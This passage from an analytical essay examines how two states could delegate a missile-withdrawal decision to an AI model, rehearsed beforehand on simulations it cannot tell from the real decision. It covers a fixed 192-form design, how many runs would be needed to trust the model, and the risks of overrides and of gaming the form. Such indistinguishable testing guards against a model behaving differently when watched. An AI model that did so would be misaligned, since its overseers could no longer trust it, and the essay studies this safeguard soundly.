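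With the payoffs used here, an agent that has watched the simulations loses an average of 1.97 points if it cheats by holding. It has a 1 per cent chance of being real, in which case holding gains it 1 point. Otherwise the agents above it will see that it held and hold too, which costs it 2 points. Cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the chance of refusal is no more than two thirds.

At 1 per cent, though, the chain contains 99 simulations on average. Producing that many is easy when the situation is a payoff table, but for a missile crisis, A and B would need 99 versions that the model couldn't distinguish from the real one. The method can also support unfair bargains. For example, one side could insist on holding while the other pulls back whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

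It would be easier for A to hide the result from B until B has moved. B's model can be told that A has run a copy, as long as the copy is told the same thing, because the two briefings still match. But A would have to keep the result from B's spies, and it couldn't start preparing its own withdrawal where B's satellites could see it. It also couldn't publish a reassuring result to calm the crisis.

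### Making the real decision simpler

These arrangements all try to make the simulation as detailed as the crisis. A and B could instead simplify the real decision to match the simulation. Kovarik and colleagues ask whether any agent is advanced enough to do a given task, yet simple enough to be put in a simulation of the task that it can't tell from reality. For a missile withdrawal, the two states could try to design the task so that such an agent exists.

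They would have to agree on the design in peacetime. It has four parts:

1. **A fixed list of actions.** B's model chooses "pull back" or "hold", and nothing else.
2. **A fixed form.** The model reads one short form and has no tools, memory or network connection.
3. **A set time.** The two states complete the form at noon on an agreed day, and nobody can change it afterward.
4. **A binding output.** B must do what the model chooses, and A must do the same as B.

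The form might look like this:

| Field | Possible entries | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A's launchers outside their bases | None, 1–10, 11–50, more than 50 | B, by satellite |
| B's launchers outside their bases | None, 1–10, 11–50, more than 50 | A, by satellite |
| Shots across the border in the past three days | None, some, disputed | Both |
| Who carried out the last output | Both, only A, only B, neither | Both |

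None of these entries requires either state to open its files. Coe and Vaynman found a similar pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. The most successful arms agreement between the world wars limited only the building of large warships, which governments could verify by spying.

### What the design buys

The form has 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 192 possible versions, so A can run the copy on every situation that can arise and no longer has to guess which are likely. The total variation distance between simulated and real contexts, which A could not measure for an open-ended crisis, therefore no longer matters.

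If A's possible loss is a thousand times its possible gain, A needs the model to withdraw at least 99.9 per cent of the time on any form where A is counting on it to do so. To be 95 per cent confident of this for all 192 forms at once, A would need about 8,250 runs of each without a single "hold", or 1.6 million runs in total. That is about four times the number of answers Jensen and colleagues collected for their nuclear benchmark. If the machine also fixed its random draws in advance, one run of each form would be enough.

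Rehearsals and the real decision use the same form, so B can't give the model a false briefing, and the model can't tell a rehearsal from the real decision. Both governments know how the rehearsals came out, but the model never receives the results.

The remaining danger to A is that B's model chooses "pull back" and B's president decides to hold anyway.

A fair objection is that running every form only gives A and B a list of 192 situations with an answer for each, which they could have written by hand and signed as a treaty. The model might save them from negotiating each line, and each side might accept its answers more readily than the other's proposals. But A can rely on the list mainly because the decision is so narrow and B has promised to follow it, and both would also be true of a treaty written without AI.

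### What the design costs

The form leaves out almost everything about the real situation. A form that counted launchers in Cuba in October 1962 would have left out the 80 nuclear warheads that Washington didn't know about. In the missile standoff, B's generals might discover on the morning of the decision that A is preparing to attack missiles on the road. The model would still choose "pull back", and B's president would be reckless to follow that choice.

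The two states could let either side cancel before noon, in which case both hold and get 1 each. A president who would otherwise have defied the machine could then cancel, and A would get 1 instead of 0. This is a better remedy than adding a space for urgent information, which would bring back the open-ended briefing. But nervous governments might cancel so often that the missiles rarely move.

They could also remove the reason for the generals' fear. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a kind of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, and each checks the other's step before taking its own. A might move its strike aircraft out of range, and B might then move its air defenses away from the border. If the generals then put the chance of a strike below 15 per cent, pulling back would again be B's better choice. But the steps have to be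 arranged so that neither side ever gains by stopping halfway, and the paper notes that this isn't always possible.

Officials will also feel pressure to override the machine. In the payoff table, B gains 1 point by holding after A has begun to pull back. A penalty, such as forfeiting money that both states have deposited with a neutral bank, could remove that temptation. If A would catch B cheating only half the time, the penalty has to be worth more than 2 points. A deposit might work for an ordinary dispute, but it will not restrain a government that thinks it is about to be attacked.

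Fearon treats this as a second cause of war, separate from secrecy. Two states may know everything about each other and still be unable to keep a bargain, because each would do better by attacking first. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if B does, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stakes by fighting. A would need at least 60 per cent of the stakes to refrain from attacking, but B would rather attack than let A have more than 50 per cent, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often this large, but missiles are easier to hit while they are moving, so the withdrawal could temporarily increase it.

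Finally, the conflict may move to whatever the form doesn't cover. B could keep exactly ten launchers outside its bases, because an eleventh would change the entry, and spend its money on submarines instead. Both states know how the model responds to every form, so each can arrange the facts to get the answer it wants. They would also argue about what counts as a launcher.

The partial test ban of 1963 had a gap of this kind. Scientists couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed left out underground tests. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, and as Daley points out, neither came from a technical expert. A and B would have to make the same political judgment about what their form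 leaves out.

They could not do this during a crisis. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing the verification system for the later comprehensive test ban, and thinks that agreements on AI would need much faster cycles of joint testing. A and B might begin with something small, such as withdrawing a few launchers each month. Neither would lose much if the other cheated, and both would learn whether presidents follow the output. They would still not know whether a president would follow it when the whole missile force was at stake.
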